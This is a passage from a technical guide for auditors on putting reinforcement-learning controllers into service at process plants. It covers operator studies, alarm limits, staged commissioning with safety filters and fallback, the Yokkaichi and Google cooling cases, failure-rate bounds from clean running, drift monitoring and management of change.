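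The study did not compare engineers who had SHAP with engineers who didn't, although the company's usual tools had not revealed the causes in the later product. The lack of a comparison matters less here than in inspection, because a wrong suggestion about a cause wastes a trial batch, while a wrong explanation of a single pipe reading may go unnoticed until the pipe leaks.

### What ratings of clarity measure

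Many studies ask people to rate explanations instead of testing their decisions. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built a system for a robot that places screws in holes. The system stores information about the robot's tasks, datasets and models as a network of linked facts, called a knowledge graph. A language model (a 2024 version of GPT-4o) looks up the relevant facts and answers the user's question.

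Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers from a developer's point of view and eight from a factory worker's. Average ratings for helpfulness, structure and length were in the middle to upper part of a five-point scale. Ratings in the worker role varied more, and participants pointed to unexplained technical terms and wanted a short summary first. This agrees with a 100-participant experiment, cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

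Such ratings can help a team improve the wording. They can't show whether a worker would notice a wrong answer, because the researchers had checked every answer for correctness beforehand. In addition, the "worker" ratings came from AI professionals imagining what a worker would need.

Bayer and colleagues' separate stress tests are more informative for an auditor. When asked which task was easier, the system answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, partly because the graph linked no models to picking, but perhaps only because nobody had entered any. The system also often gave guidance for actions it could not perform. Readers rating these answers for clarity might still rate them highly.

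*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* reports a small trial in which 18 participants worked through 30 simulated medical emergencies with computer advice, and seven others worked through 10 without it. Most users rated the interface well and several felt more confident, but the researchers found no objective improvement in performance. With so few participants, the trial can't rule out a benefit.

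### Trials in simulated control rooms

Operators have a harder job than inspectors because the plant keeps changing while they think. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 2024). One group had a system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended a procedure with specific values, partly using reinforcement learning. They report that the system reduced perceived workload and improved situation awareness (an operator's understanding of what the plant is doing).

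In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, an overlapping team (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also found better performance and less workload, but warned that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four kinds of support on a formaldehyde simulator and found that some behaviour helps predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm. A plant might use such signs to offer help early.

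The comparison by Abbas and colleagues tests advice, not explanations, because only the aided group received recommendations. To test explanations, a plant would give both groups the same recommendations, including some for the wrong valve, and give only one group the reasons for them.

Experiments outside process plants give some reason to expect over-reliance in such a test. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective*, explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on AI predictions, even wrong ones. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes studies with contrasting results. In one study of stock trading, people were more likely to accept a confident but wrong prediction when they saw similar examples than when they saw rules or important features.

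*Adjust for Trust* (2025) warns that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. It proposes showing a supporting explanation only when a user's trust is low, to reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. A control room would first need a reliable way to tell when an operator trusts the model too little.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

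These experiments are all too short to show what happens to operators who supervise an automatic system for years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on process control to argue that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.

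Taking over control of a plant requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a year only watching may control the plant like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act at once.

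Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

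A good controller can hide a fault. Suppose the example tank's outlet pipe slowly blocks. The controller opens the valve further to compensate, so the level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then starts to rise. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor variables for unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm on the valve position.

Explanations address only part of this problem. An operator who reads why the controller opened the valve learns something about the plant but gets no practice in controlling it. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Operators can also reject automation altogether, as at one plant where they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

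Bainbridge recommends that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Training should cover general strategies as well as known faults, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. If operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. This is another reason to prefer a readable controller.

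The paper is a short argument with no experiment, and it doesn't measure how fast operators' skills decline with a particular controller. A plant can measure this by testing operators on a simulator without the learned controller, first before the controller enters service and then every six months. If their scores fall, the plant should schedule more practice and assume in its risk analysis that operators will fail more often.

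### How many alarms one operator can handle

Control rooms already have numerical guidance on how many alarms one operator should have to handle. The standard reference is EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, it recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. An auditor should confirm these figures in the fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

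IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess a problem, act and see the process recover before dealing with the next alarm. It rates an average above two alarms per ten minutes as poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, and floods should take up less than 1 per cent of the time. These are rules of thumb for large plants with central control rooms, and the guidance advises other plants to adjust them.

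Some plants have far exceeded these limits. Human Factors 101 reports that Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's safety regulator. Plants can reduce alarms substantially. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes how the Petromidia refinery came within the EEMUA guideline, though the article reads like the software supplier's own account.

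Warnings from a learned model count towards the same allowance. At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator can handle 72 in a 12-hour shift. Suppose a model monitors 300 pumps and raises one false alarm per pump per week. That is about 21 false alarms per shift, or 30 per cent of the allowance. If the model flagged 60 per cent of healthy pumps every shift, as the Scania model did with trucks, it would exceed the allowance on its own.

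HSE also expects every alarm to have a defined response and to give the operator enough time to carry it out. A message that a pump's vibration has become "important to the model" doesn't meet that standard. The plant can send such messages to a maintenance planner, who has days to look into them, and reserve the operator's alarms for problems that need action during the shift.

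## Putting a controller into service in stages

The learned controller at Darmstadt beat the old rules in simulation but did worse than them on most measures when it ran the real heating network. Engineers can limit the harm from such surprises by handing over control gradually and writing down in advance what result would justify each step. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Silveira and Marshall, 2025) describes a similar scheme for a robot. Each stage of training improves the policy, which then either moves to a more realistic stage or goes back for more work.

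For the example tank, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Who moves the valve | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nobody, because the tank is a model | The level stays below 2.6 metres in every run, including runs with valve delays and inflow patterns that training left out |
| Engineering review | The existing controller | Engineers can explain what the policy would have done in recorded upsets, and its benefit is clear |
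| Advisory mode | The operator | Operators accept nearly all recommendations for several months, and engineers have explained every rejection |
| Closed loop within fixed limits | The learned controller, within a narrow range | The controller runs for an agreed number of hours without tripping the interlock, and every practice handover to the PID controller goes smoothly |
| Routine use | The learned controller, within a wider range | None, but a failed check sends the controller back a stage |

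The numbers are only examples, but a team should set its own before each stage starts. Otherwise, after an uneventful month, with managers waiting for the savings, the team can easily decide that an uneventful month was all the test required.

Engineers can overflow the tank on purpose only in the simulator. The review replays the plant's real records, which shows what the policy would have done but not how the tank would have responded. Advisory mode adds live instruments and their faults. In this mode a person acts on the policy's recommendations, making fewer and later changes than the policy would, so oscillation may not appear until the loop is closed.

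### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Simulators often get timing wrong. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), most simulators model actions as taking effect instantly, but real mechanical parts respond after a delay.

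Suppose the tank's controller updates every 10 seconds and the simulated valve moves instantly. A reward for correcting errors quickly then favours a controller that adds 200 litres per second of outflow for each metre of error, because this removes the whole error in one step:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - 5 \times 0.2\,e_k = 0$$

If the real valve responds one update late, the same controller produces

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - e_{k-1}$$

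An error of 4 centimetres then runs through 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 and back to 4. The level never settles, and the outflow swings between 2 and 18 litres per second every minute. If the valve is two updates late, the swings grow by about 15 per cent per update. The gentler controller from the earlier examples, which adds 10 litres per second per metre, settles the level almost as well with either delay as without one. But it would have scored worse in the simulator, so it would have been rejected in training.

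Training can exploit random errors in the simulator as well as systematic ones like this one. Suppose training compares 1,000 policies that would all cost the same on the plant, and the simulator misjudges each cost by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. On average, the policy with the lowest simulated cost will look about 6.5 per cent cheaper than it is. An auditor should therefore expect the real saving to be smaller than the simulated one, and can estimate the difference by scoring the finished policy on a second simulator that wasn't used in training.

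*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to errors in the model and to drift in the real system that the simulator doesn't track. One remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters widely during training, so the policy must work across many possible plants. In the tank example, training with random valve delays would have ruled out the fast controller. The remedy covers only the parameters somebody thought to vary, and a policy that has to suit many plants usually performs somewhat worse on the real one.

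Dann and colleagues instead used a second policy to search for regions where the simulator's errors matter most, then improved the simulator there. On continuous control tasks, this cut the prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Their method also selects which real data to collect, and plant operators may be unwilling to put the plant into some of the states this requires.

### The column at Yokkaichi

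A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, has been through all five stages. The published account comes from Yokogawa, which sells the system, and ENEOS Materials, which uses it. The fullest version is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article that reports a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's conference.

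The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. PID control and MPC already ran much of the plant, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset this balance. Sakura said the team did not want to replace conventional control where it worked well, so they looked for a process that still needed frequent attention. This choice also made success easier, since the model had to outperform manual control rather than a well-tuned automatic controller.

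The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to JSR. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and used it to train a policy. The training algorithm, which Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, needs about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then checked the policy's actions, safety and likely energy savings. When the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its benefit was unclear, they retrained it.

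A joint press release from JSR and Yokogawa (2022) describes what they checked. On past data, they checked whether control was stable and what the policy would have done when problems occurred. On live data, they checked whether control was stable, whether the product was within specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. These checks are sensible, but the release doesn't give the results needed to pass, so an outsider can't tell how hard the tests were.

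For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the values they accepted into the DCS. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes described the system in March 2021, when people still made every decision. At that time, the design limited the output to the equipment's safe operating range, and the developers tested the system with a year of real plant data. The council's guideline is stricter with models that act directly, so an auditor should make sure the plant repeats the safety assessment before closing the loop.

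The model then controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeovers or off-specification product during that time. Fixed rules limited the model's actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over manually, but some people on shift considered it. An auditor should ask for the time of each call, what the column was doing and what answer the operator got. The operators were free to stop the model but asked first, which would waste time in an emergency. The calls also suggest that six months of typing in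 accepted values had not shown the operators everything the policy would do on its own.

After a maintenance shutdown, the model went back into service. Over the next year it worked despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control had. That saving is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not of the plant's total (Yokogawa, 2023). Because it comes from comparing two periods, changes in feed or equipment may account for part of it. By 2026, according to Control Global, the model had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem that the company attributed to it.

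Yokogawa's accounts conflict on whether the model was replaced, which matters to an auditor. Its 2023 release states that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Its later customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the later account is right, the controller that ran for the 840 hours was not the one that ran for the following years.

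Yokogawa has since introduced the same algorithm in three phases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs unwanted gases, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

### Cooling buildings without a simulator

Google's data centres also moved from advice to direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that a system had been recommending cooling settings since 2016. Operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort, and asked whether the system could act by itself. By August 2018 it was doing so in several data centres, within deliberately narrow limits that Google planned to widen. The improvement over past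 performance grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later.

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to adapt the method to a university's cooling plant and to a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes these trials. Every five minutes, the controller chose values for 12 actions, such as chiller temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 combinations within 59 fixed limits on the actions. Ten networks then predicted each combination's energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures. The controller discarded every combination predicted to break a limit and usually picked the remaining one with the best energy score.

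The old rules and the learned controller alternated daily for three months. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is better evidence than the before-and-after figure from Yokkaichi, and the old rules were a strong baseline because Trane had retuned them for the trial. But both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so they would probably be smaller over a whole summer.

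Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they trained their networks on plant records, in which the old rules had kept many settings constant. The first networks learned to predict energy use while ignoring the actions. Their average errors were low, but a network that ignores the actions can't be used to choose between them. The team caught this with tests based on engineering knowledge. At a cooling demand of about 200 tons, for example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one, while at 800 tons it takes less. The tests covered a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main criterion for putting a new model into service.

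Passing required further changes. The researchers cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. Even then, the networks failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. On those days, the controller deliberately experimented by trying a promising but uncertain action 5 per cent of the time, or about 14 times a day. Many chemical plants could not tolerate such experiments, though a building can.

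The limits also caused trouble. The building managers had never had to write them as formulas before, and some of the formulas contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that even the old rules broke them. The team found some of these by looking for occasions when the old rules had done something the learned controller was not allowed to do, and then relaxed the limits with Trane's help. This was reasonable for comfort limits in a building, but in a chemical plant, people who want a controller to perform better should not decide which of its limits are too tight.

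Sensors stuck, jumped or used different units from the limits their readings were checked against. At one point a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which still delivered water at 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would deliver water 2 °F above the limit until the model adapted.

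The researchers also used hand-written rules, rather than the networks, to choose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The trials were too short to show how much each of these fixes contributed.

### Keeping the model in advisory mode

A plant can take advice from a system without letting it control the process. Evonik Oxeno uses COMPAS this way at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, where operators make every decision, according to Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (November 2026). In one application, the plant separates 1-butene from molecules that closely resemble it, which takes a lot of steam. Such plants often make the product purer than necessary to be safe, and COMPAS estimates how much of that extra purity they can give up.

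The engineers first built a conventional simulation and checked it against operating data. They used it to calculate more than a million operating states, then trained networks to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard. By Evonik's figures, steam use per unit of product has fallen by about 6 per cent and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8 per cent, and the team sees potential to save 9 to 18 per cent in the long run. Evonik is also testing a system from Imubit in Singapore that gives advice without acting on the plant, according to GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026).

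How sensible it is to stop at advisory mode depends largely on how often somebody has to act. The two valves at Yokkaichi needed about 96 adjustments a day, so the controller was largely meant to relieve the operators of that work. When a recommended operating point stays valid for hours, an operator can easily enter it by hand.

Advisory mode is safer only if the operator can notice a bad recommendation. An operator can't redo a simulation of a million states and may accept whatever the dashboard shows. For a purity target, a laboratory sample or an online analyser can provide the check, and an auditor should ask whether its result arrives before the product leaves the plant. The auditor should also ask for the recommendations that operators rejected. The plant's record contains only the consequences of the ones they accepted, so it overstates how well the model would perform in closed loop.

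### Limits, filters and fallback

Once the loop is closed, the simplest protection is a fixed range for each action. The tank's controller might have to keep the outflow between 5 and 15 litres per second and change it by no more than 1 litre per second at each update. Software can enforce such limits with certainty, but they don't depend on the tank's state. For example, an outflow of 8 litres per second is harmless when the water level is 2 metres but risky when the level is 2.59 metres and the inflow is high.

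A safety filter does take the state into account. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the plant safe, and a scheme for overriding the original controller. For the tank, the monitor could predict the next level using the highest expected inflow, 11 litres per second:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + 5\,(0.011 - u_k)$$

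Here $u_k$ is the proposed outflow in cubic metres per second. If the filter must keep the level at or below 2.6 metres and the level is now 2.59 metres, it rejects a proposed outflow of 8 litres per second, which could let the level rise to 2.605 metres, and substitutes 9 litres per second.

A filter that steps in only at the boundary can make the control jerky, because the learned controller may keep pushing the level back towards it. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the level may approach the boundary. If the level may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.6 metres in each update, the filter requires at least 7 litres per second at 2.5 metres and 10.6 at 2.59 metres, so the correction builds gradually. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how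 a filter should intervene.

*Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs fresh estimates of the plant's state, a correction that the equipment can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. With the outlet shut and 11 litres per second flowing in, a minute-old reading could be 33 centimetres too low. If the gauge freezes, the filter gives no protection, so a filter that shares the controller's gauge doesn't count as an independent protection layer.

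Some filters are also learned, and they make mistakes too. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use such a filter's recent errors to adjust when it intervenes. This reduced violations in their simulations, but they call the result a soft guarantee, not a hard one.

The cooling trials used a learned filter of this kind. It added one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions as a safety margin. If that spread matched the true prediction error and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. The managers accepted occasional violations, and the old rules broke the limits about as often in the trial the researchers show results for. That margin would be far too small for a limit that prevents a fire.

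A learned controller also needs a safe way to hand control back to another system. In the cooling trials, the old rules took over automatically if no permitted action remained or if the controller exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the controller off, but only a person at Trane could switch it on again, which stops a faulty controller from repeatedly taking and losing control.

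A handover can upset the plant if the two controllers would set the valve to different positions. A bumpless transfer prevents this by starting the new controller from the current valve position. Suppose a PID controller takes over from a learned controller that is releasing 14 litres per second, with the level 10 centimetres too high. If the PID controller's proportional gain is 10 litres per second per metre, its proportional term contributes 1 litre per second. Leaving out the derivative term, the software must therefore preset the integral term to 13 litres per second. If the integral term still held an old value of 10, the outflow would drop at once from 14 to 11 litres per second while the level was too high.

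The integral term can cause a worse jolt if it keeps running in the background. Suppose the learned controller holds the tank at 1.7 metres overnight while the idle PID controller still has a setpoint of 2 metres. The integral term accumulates the difference all night, and the PID controller shuts the outlet when it takes over. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among the eight safety mechanisms in Google's data centres. An auditor should ask to see it work at different levels and flows. The daily changeovers in the cooling trials gave dozens of chances to rehearse, but the savings figures exclude the two hours after each changeover, so they can't be used to judge how smoothly the transfers went.

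At Yokkaichi, stopping the model presumably means that operators go back to adjusting the two valves by hand, since they did so every 15 minutes for years before the model was introduced. By 2026, the model had been adjusting the valves for more than four years. If Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies here, operators were best prepared to take over during the 35-day test and are probably less prepared now. Regular practice would keep their manual skills usable.

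### What clean running proves

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to Yokkaichi and compares the bound with $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, the least strict end of the SIL 1 range for functions in frequent use.

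| Running time without failure | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year | Compared with $10^{-5}$ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (the 2022 test) | 0.0036 | 31 | 360 times higher |
| 35,000 hours (about four years) | 0.000086 | 0.75 | 9 times higher |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 0.00001 | 0.09 | equal |

The true failure rate may be far below these bounds, and the simulations, the engineering review and knowledge of the process all give reasons to think so. But operating hours alone can't establish it. The 35-day test could not rule out a failure every 12 days. Four years of routine use still could not rule out one every 16 months, which would be too frequent for a SIL 1 function. ENEOS doesn't claim that the model performs such a function, and doesn't need to because of the interlocks.

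Even these bounds depend on generous assumptions. The 35,000 hours cover four full years, including time when the plant was shut down for maintenance. Adding them together also assumes that the controller never changed, because strictly the count should restart with each new version. The bounds also assume a constant failure rate, which requires future conditions to resemble past ones. The 35-day test took place entirely in winter, so it provided little evidence about how the controller would perform in August, although the following year did include that month.

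What counts as a failure matters just as much. Sakura reports no problems related to the model, but that could leave out a frozen gauge that the model handled badly or a time when an operator switched the model off as a precaution. For a safety argument, the plant should count every event in which the controller would have caused harm if an interlock or a person had not intervened. One such event in 35,000 hours would raise the upper bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or 1.2 per year.

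Selective publicity also distorts the record. A controller that fails on average once every 840 hours has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 35-day test without a failure. If several companies ran such tests and only the successful ones issued press releases, the public would see only perfect trials. An auditor who relies on a vendor's record should therefore ask for results from every installation, including those the vendor or customer abandoned.

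By the same formula, engineers would need three years of closed-loop operation without a trip to support a claim that the tank's controller trips the interlock less than once a year. Ten similar tanks could together complete three years of operation in under four months, but only if they are alike enough to share a failure rate, and four months might miss a whole season. Few companies will wait three years before moving to routine use. They can learn sooner from milder events that happen more often, such as the safety filter overriding the controller or the level passing 2.4 metres. If the filter overrides the controller twice in the first week and 15 times in the fourth, the engineers have good reason to return the controller to advisory mode, even though it has never tripped the interlock.

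## Watching a running controller and approving changes

Drift can make a controller in routine use perform worse even if no one changes it. Plant staff can detect much of this decline from records the DCS already keeps, without inspecting the network's internals. Fixing the problem means changing the controller or the plant, and either change can invalidate tests the controller passed earlier.

### Comparing a loop with the best possible control

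Harris (1989), in *Assessment of control loop performance*, showed that engineers can use data recorded in ordinary operation to estimate the best control a loop could achieve. They also need to know the loop's delay, the time between the valve moving and the first visible effect. The controller can't counteract a disturbance in the measurements until that delay has passed, so some variation is unavoidable.

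On the example tank, the controller acts every 10 seconds and the next reading shows the effect, so the delay is one interval. Suppose random changes in inflow move the level by 1 centimetre (one standard deviation) between readings, and the controller adds 27 litres per second of outflow per metre of error. The error in centimetres then follows

$$e_{k+1} = 0.87\,e_k + a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the new disturbance, with a variance of 1 cm². An engineer who knows nothing about the controller can fit this equation to recorded levels. Each disturbance has an effect of 1, then 0.87, 0.75, 0.65 and so on at later readings. Squaring and adding these gives the variance of the level:

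$$1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + \dots = 4 \text{ cm}^2$$

No feedback controller can remove the first term, but an ideal one would remove all the others. The loop's score is the lowest possible variance divided by the actual variance, or 1/4 = 0.25. If the delay were three intervals, the first three terms would be unavoidable. *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* (Harris and Seppala) inverts the ratio, so the same loop scores 4, or 0.75 on a second scale where 0 is best. An auditor should check which version a dashboard uses.

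A score of 0.25 means the level's standard deviation could in theory halve, from 2 centimetres to 1. That would take a gain of 200 litres per second per metre, and the controller with that gain never settled when the valve responded one update late. The gentle controller from the earlier examples, with a gain of 10 litres per second per metre, scores only 0.10. A low score may therefore reflect a sensible choice. It may also come from a sticking valve, an oscillating unit upstream or a PID controller that can't do better, and the score alone doesn't identify the cause.

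High scores can mislead too. If a failed gauge returns only random noise around 2 metres, its readings have no predictable pattern, so the loop scores close to 1 while the tank fills. A loop can also score 1 and still miss its product specification. Harris and Seppala conclude that the process itself is then inadequate and that only a shorter delay or smaller disturbances would help. They also recommend measuring squared deviations from the setpoint instead of the variance, because a level that stays 30 centimetres too high does not increase the variance.

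An error in the assumed delay also changes the calculated score. When the valve is one update late, the gentle controller's score is 0.19, but an engineer who still assumed a delay of one interval would calculate 0.09.

For routine monitoring, a more realistic benchmark is often better. Harris and Seppala describe one by Horch and Isaksson in which engineers choose how quickly errors should die away. If they choose 5 per cent per update, the gentle controller scores 1. If the score later fell to 0.6, they would know that something had changed, but not what.

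The method assumes that the loop behaves linearly around one operating point, but a learned controller may respond sharply at one level and hardly at all at another. A linear equation then misses some predictable variation, which the method counts as unavoidable, making the score too high. Engineers can reduce the problem by scoring narrow operating ranges separately and leaving out periods when a limit overrode the controller. If the learned controller lets the level float to save energy, it isn't meant to hold the level steady, and the score is more useful for the PID loops beneath it.

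### Other signs of trouble

Operators show what they think of a controller each time they switch it off. Harris and Seppala treat the share of time in service as an important but insufficient measure. A controller that is on for 98 per cent of a 30-day month is off for about 14 hours, and if those hours include every upset, the operators trust it only when the plant is running steadily. The auditor should therefore read the log of when operators switched it off, as well as the percentage.

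It is a warning sign if the safety filter overrides the controller more and more often, but zero overrides may mean that somebody has disconnected the filter. Operators can check by sending the filter a dangerous action in test mode and seeing whether the filter overrides it.

Another signal is how far current inputs are from the training data. Checking each input's range separately is not enough. Suppose the tank's valve opening and outflow had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.95 in training, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their current distances from average in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

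$$d = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If the valve and outflow readings are both 1.5 above average, $d$ is 1.5. If the valve is 1.5 above and the outflow 1.5 below, $d$ is 9.5, although neither reading is unusual by itself. A partly blocked outlet pipe would produce this pattern. A change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as a catalyst giving less product at the same temperature and flow, won't show up in $d$.

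Sensor validation checks whether the readings are correct. If flow meters show 1 litre per second more entering the tank than leaving it for ten minutes, the level should rise by 30 centimetres. If the level gauge shows no rise, either the gauge has frozen or a flow meter is wrong. This check requires a real inflow meter, because an inflow estimate that a network infers from the gauge can't be used to detect a fault in that gauge.

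### How quickly a monitor notices drift

Drift monitors have to balance delay against false alarms. Suppose a laboratory measures a product's concentration once a day, and engineers record how far a model's estimate is too high, in units of the error's normal standard deviation. One rule raises an alarm when a single day's error exceeds 3. Another, the cumulative sum, adds each day's error minus 0.5 to a running total, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches 5. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, the average waits in days are approximately:

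| Shift in the model's error | Single-day rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 741 | 930 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 161 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum finds small shifts about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. Even so, a plant with 300 such models would get a false alarm roughly every three days. Errors on successive days are often correlated, which usually makes false alarms more frequent. The auditor should therefore ask for the false alarm rate measured while the plant was known to be healthy.

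All these delays start when the true values arrive. If technicians measure pipe thickness once a year, a monitor based on errors can't detect a problem before the next measurement. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case in which nobody was comparing results. A medicines manufacturer used an AI tool to grade the risk of departures from procedure, and quality staff approved every grade. When reviewers put a few months of grades side by side, they found that one site had never received a high grade. That site did packaging, but the model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and gave low or medium grades when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of those events should have been graded high.

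If the software had checked the site against a list of the sites in the training data before each use, it would have caught the problem on the first day, without a drift statistic.

### Management of change

Process plants review modifications before making them, under a formal procedure called management of change. The US process safety rule of 1992 requires this procedure at sites that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. The procedure covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except like-for-like replacements. The plant must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and must inform and train the affected workers before start-up. The plant specifies in its procedure who authorises the change.

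The like-for-like exemption is risky for a learned controller. A new valve of the same model may respond faster than the worn one the controller trained on. Retraining isn't a like-for-like replacement either, since two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can rely on different sensors. Even an unchanged model needs a review if it is used for a new task. Pharmaceutical Online reports that after the grading error, the manufacturer began requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site outside its training data.

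For the tank, the manager responsible for the unit could approve changes on the advice of a control engineer, with a process safety engineer also signing anything that affects limits or interlocks. The people who trained the model should supply evidence but not approve their own work. The tests to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, same inputs and limits | Input sweeps, proofs of limits, simulation with faults, a period in advisory mode |
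| New gauge or valve | Sensor checks, response time, simulation with the new equipment, handover to the PID controller |
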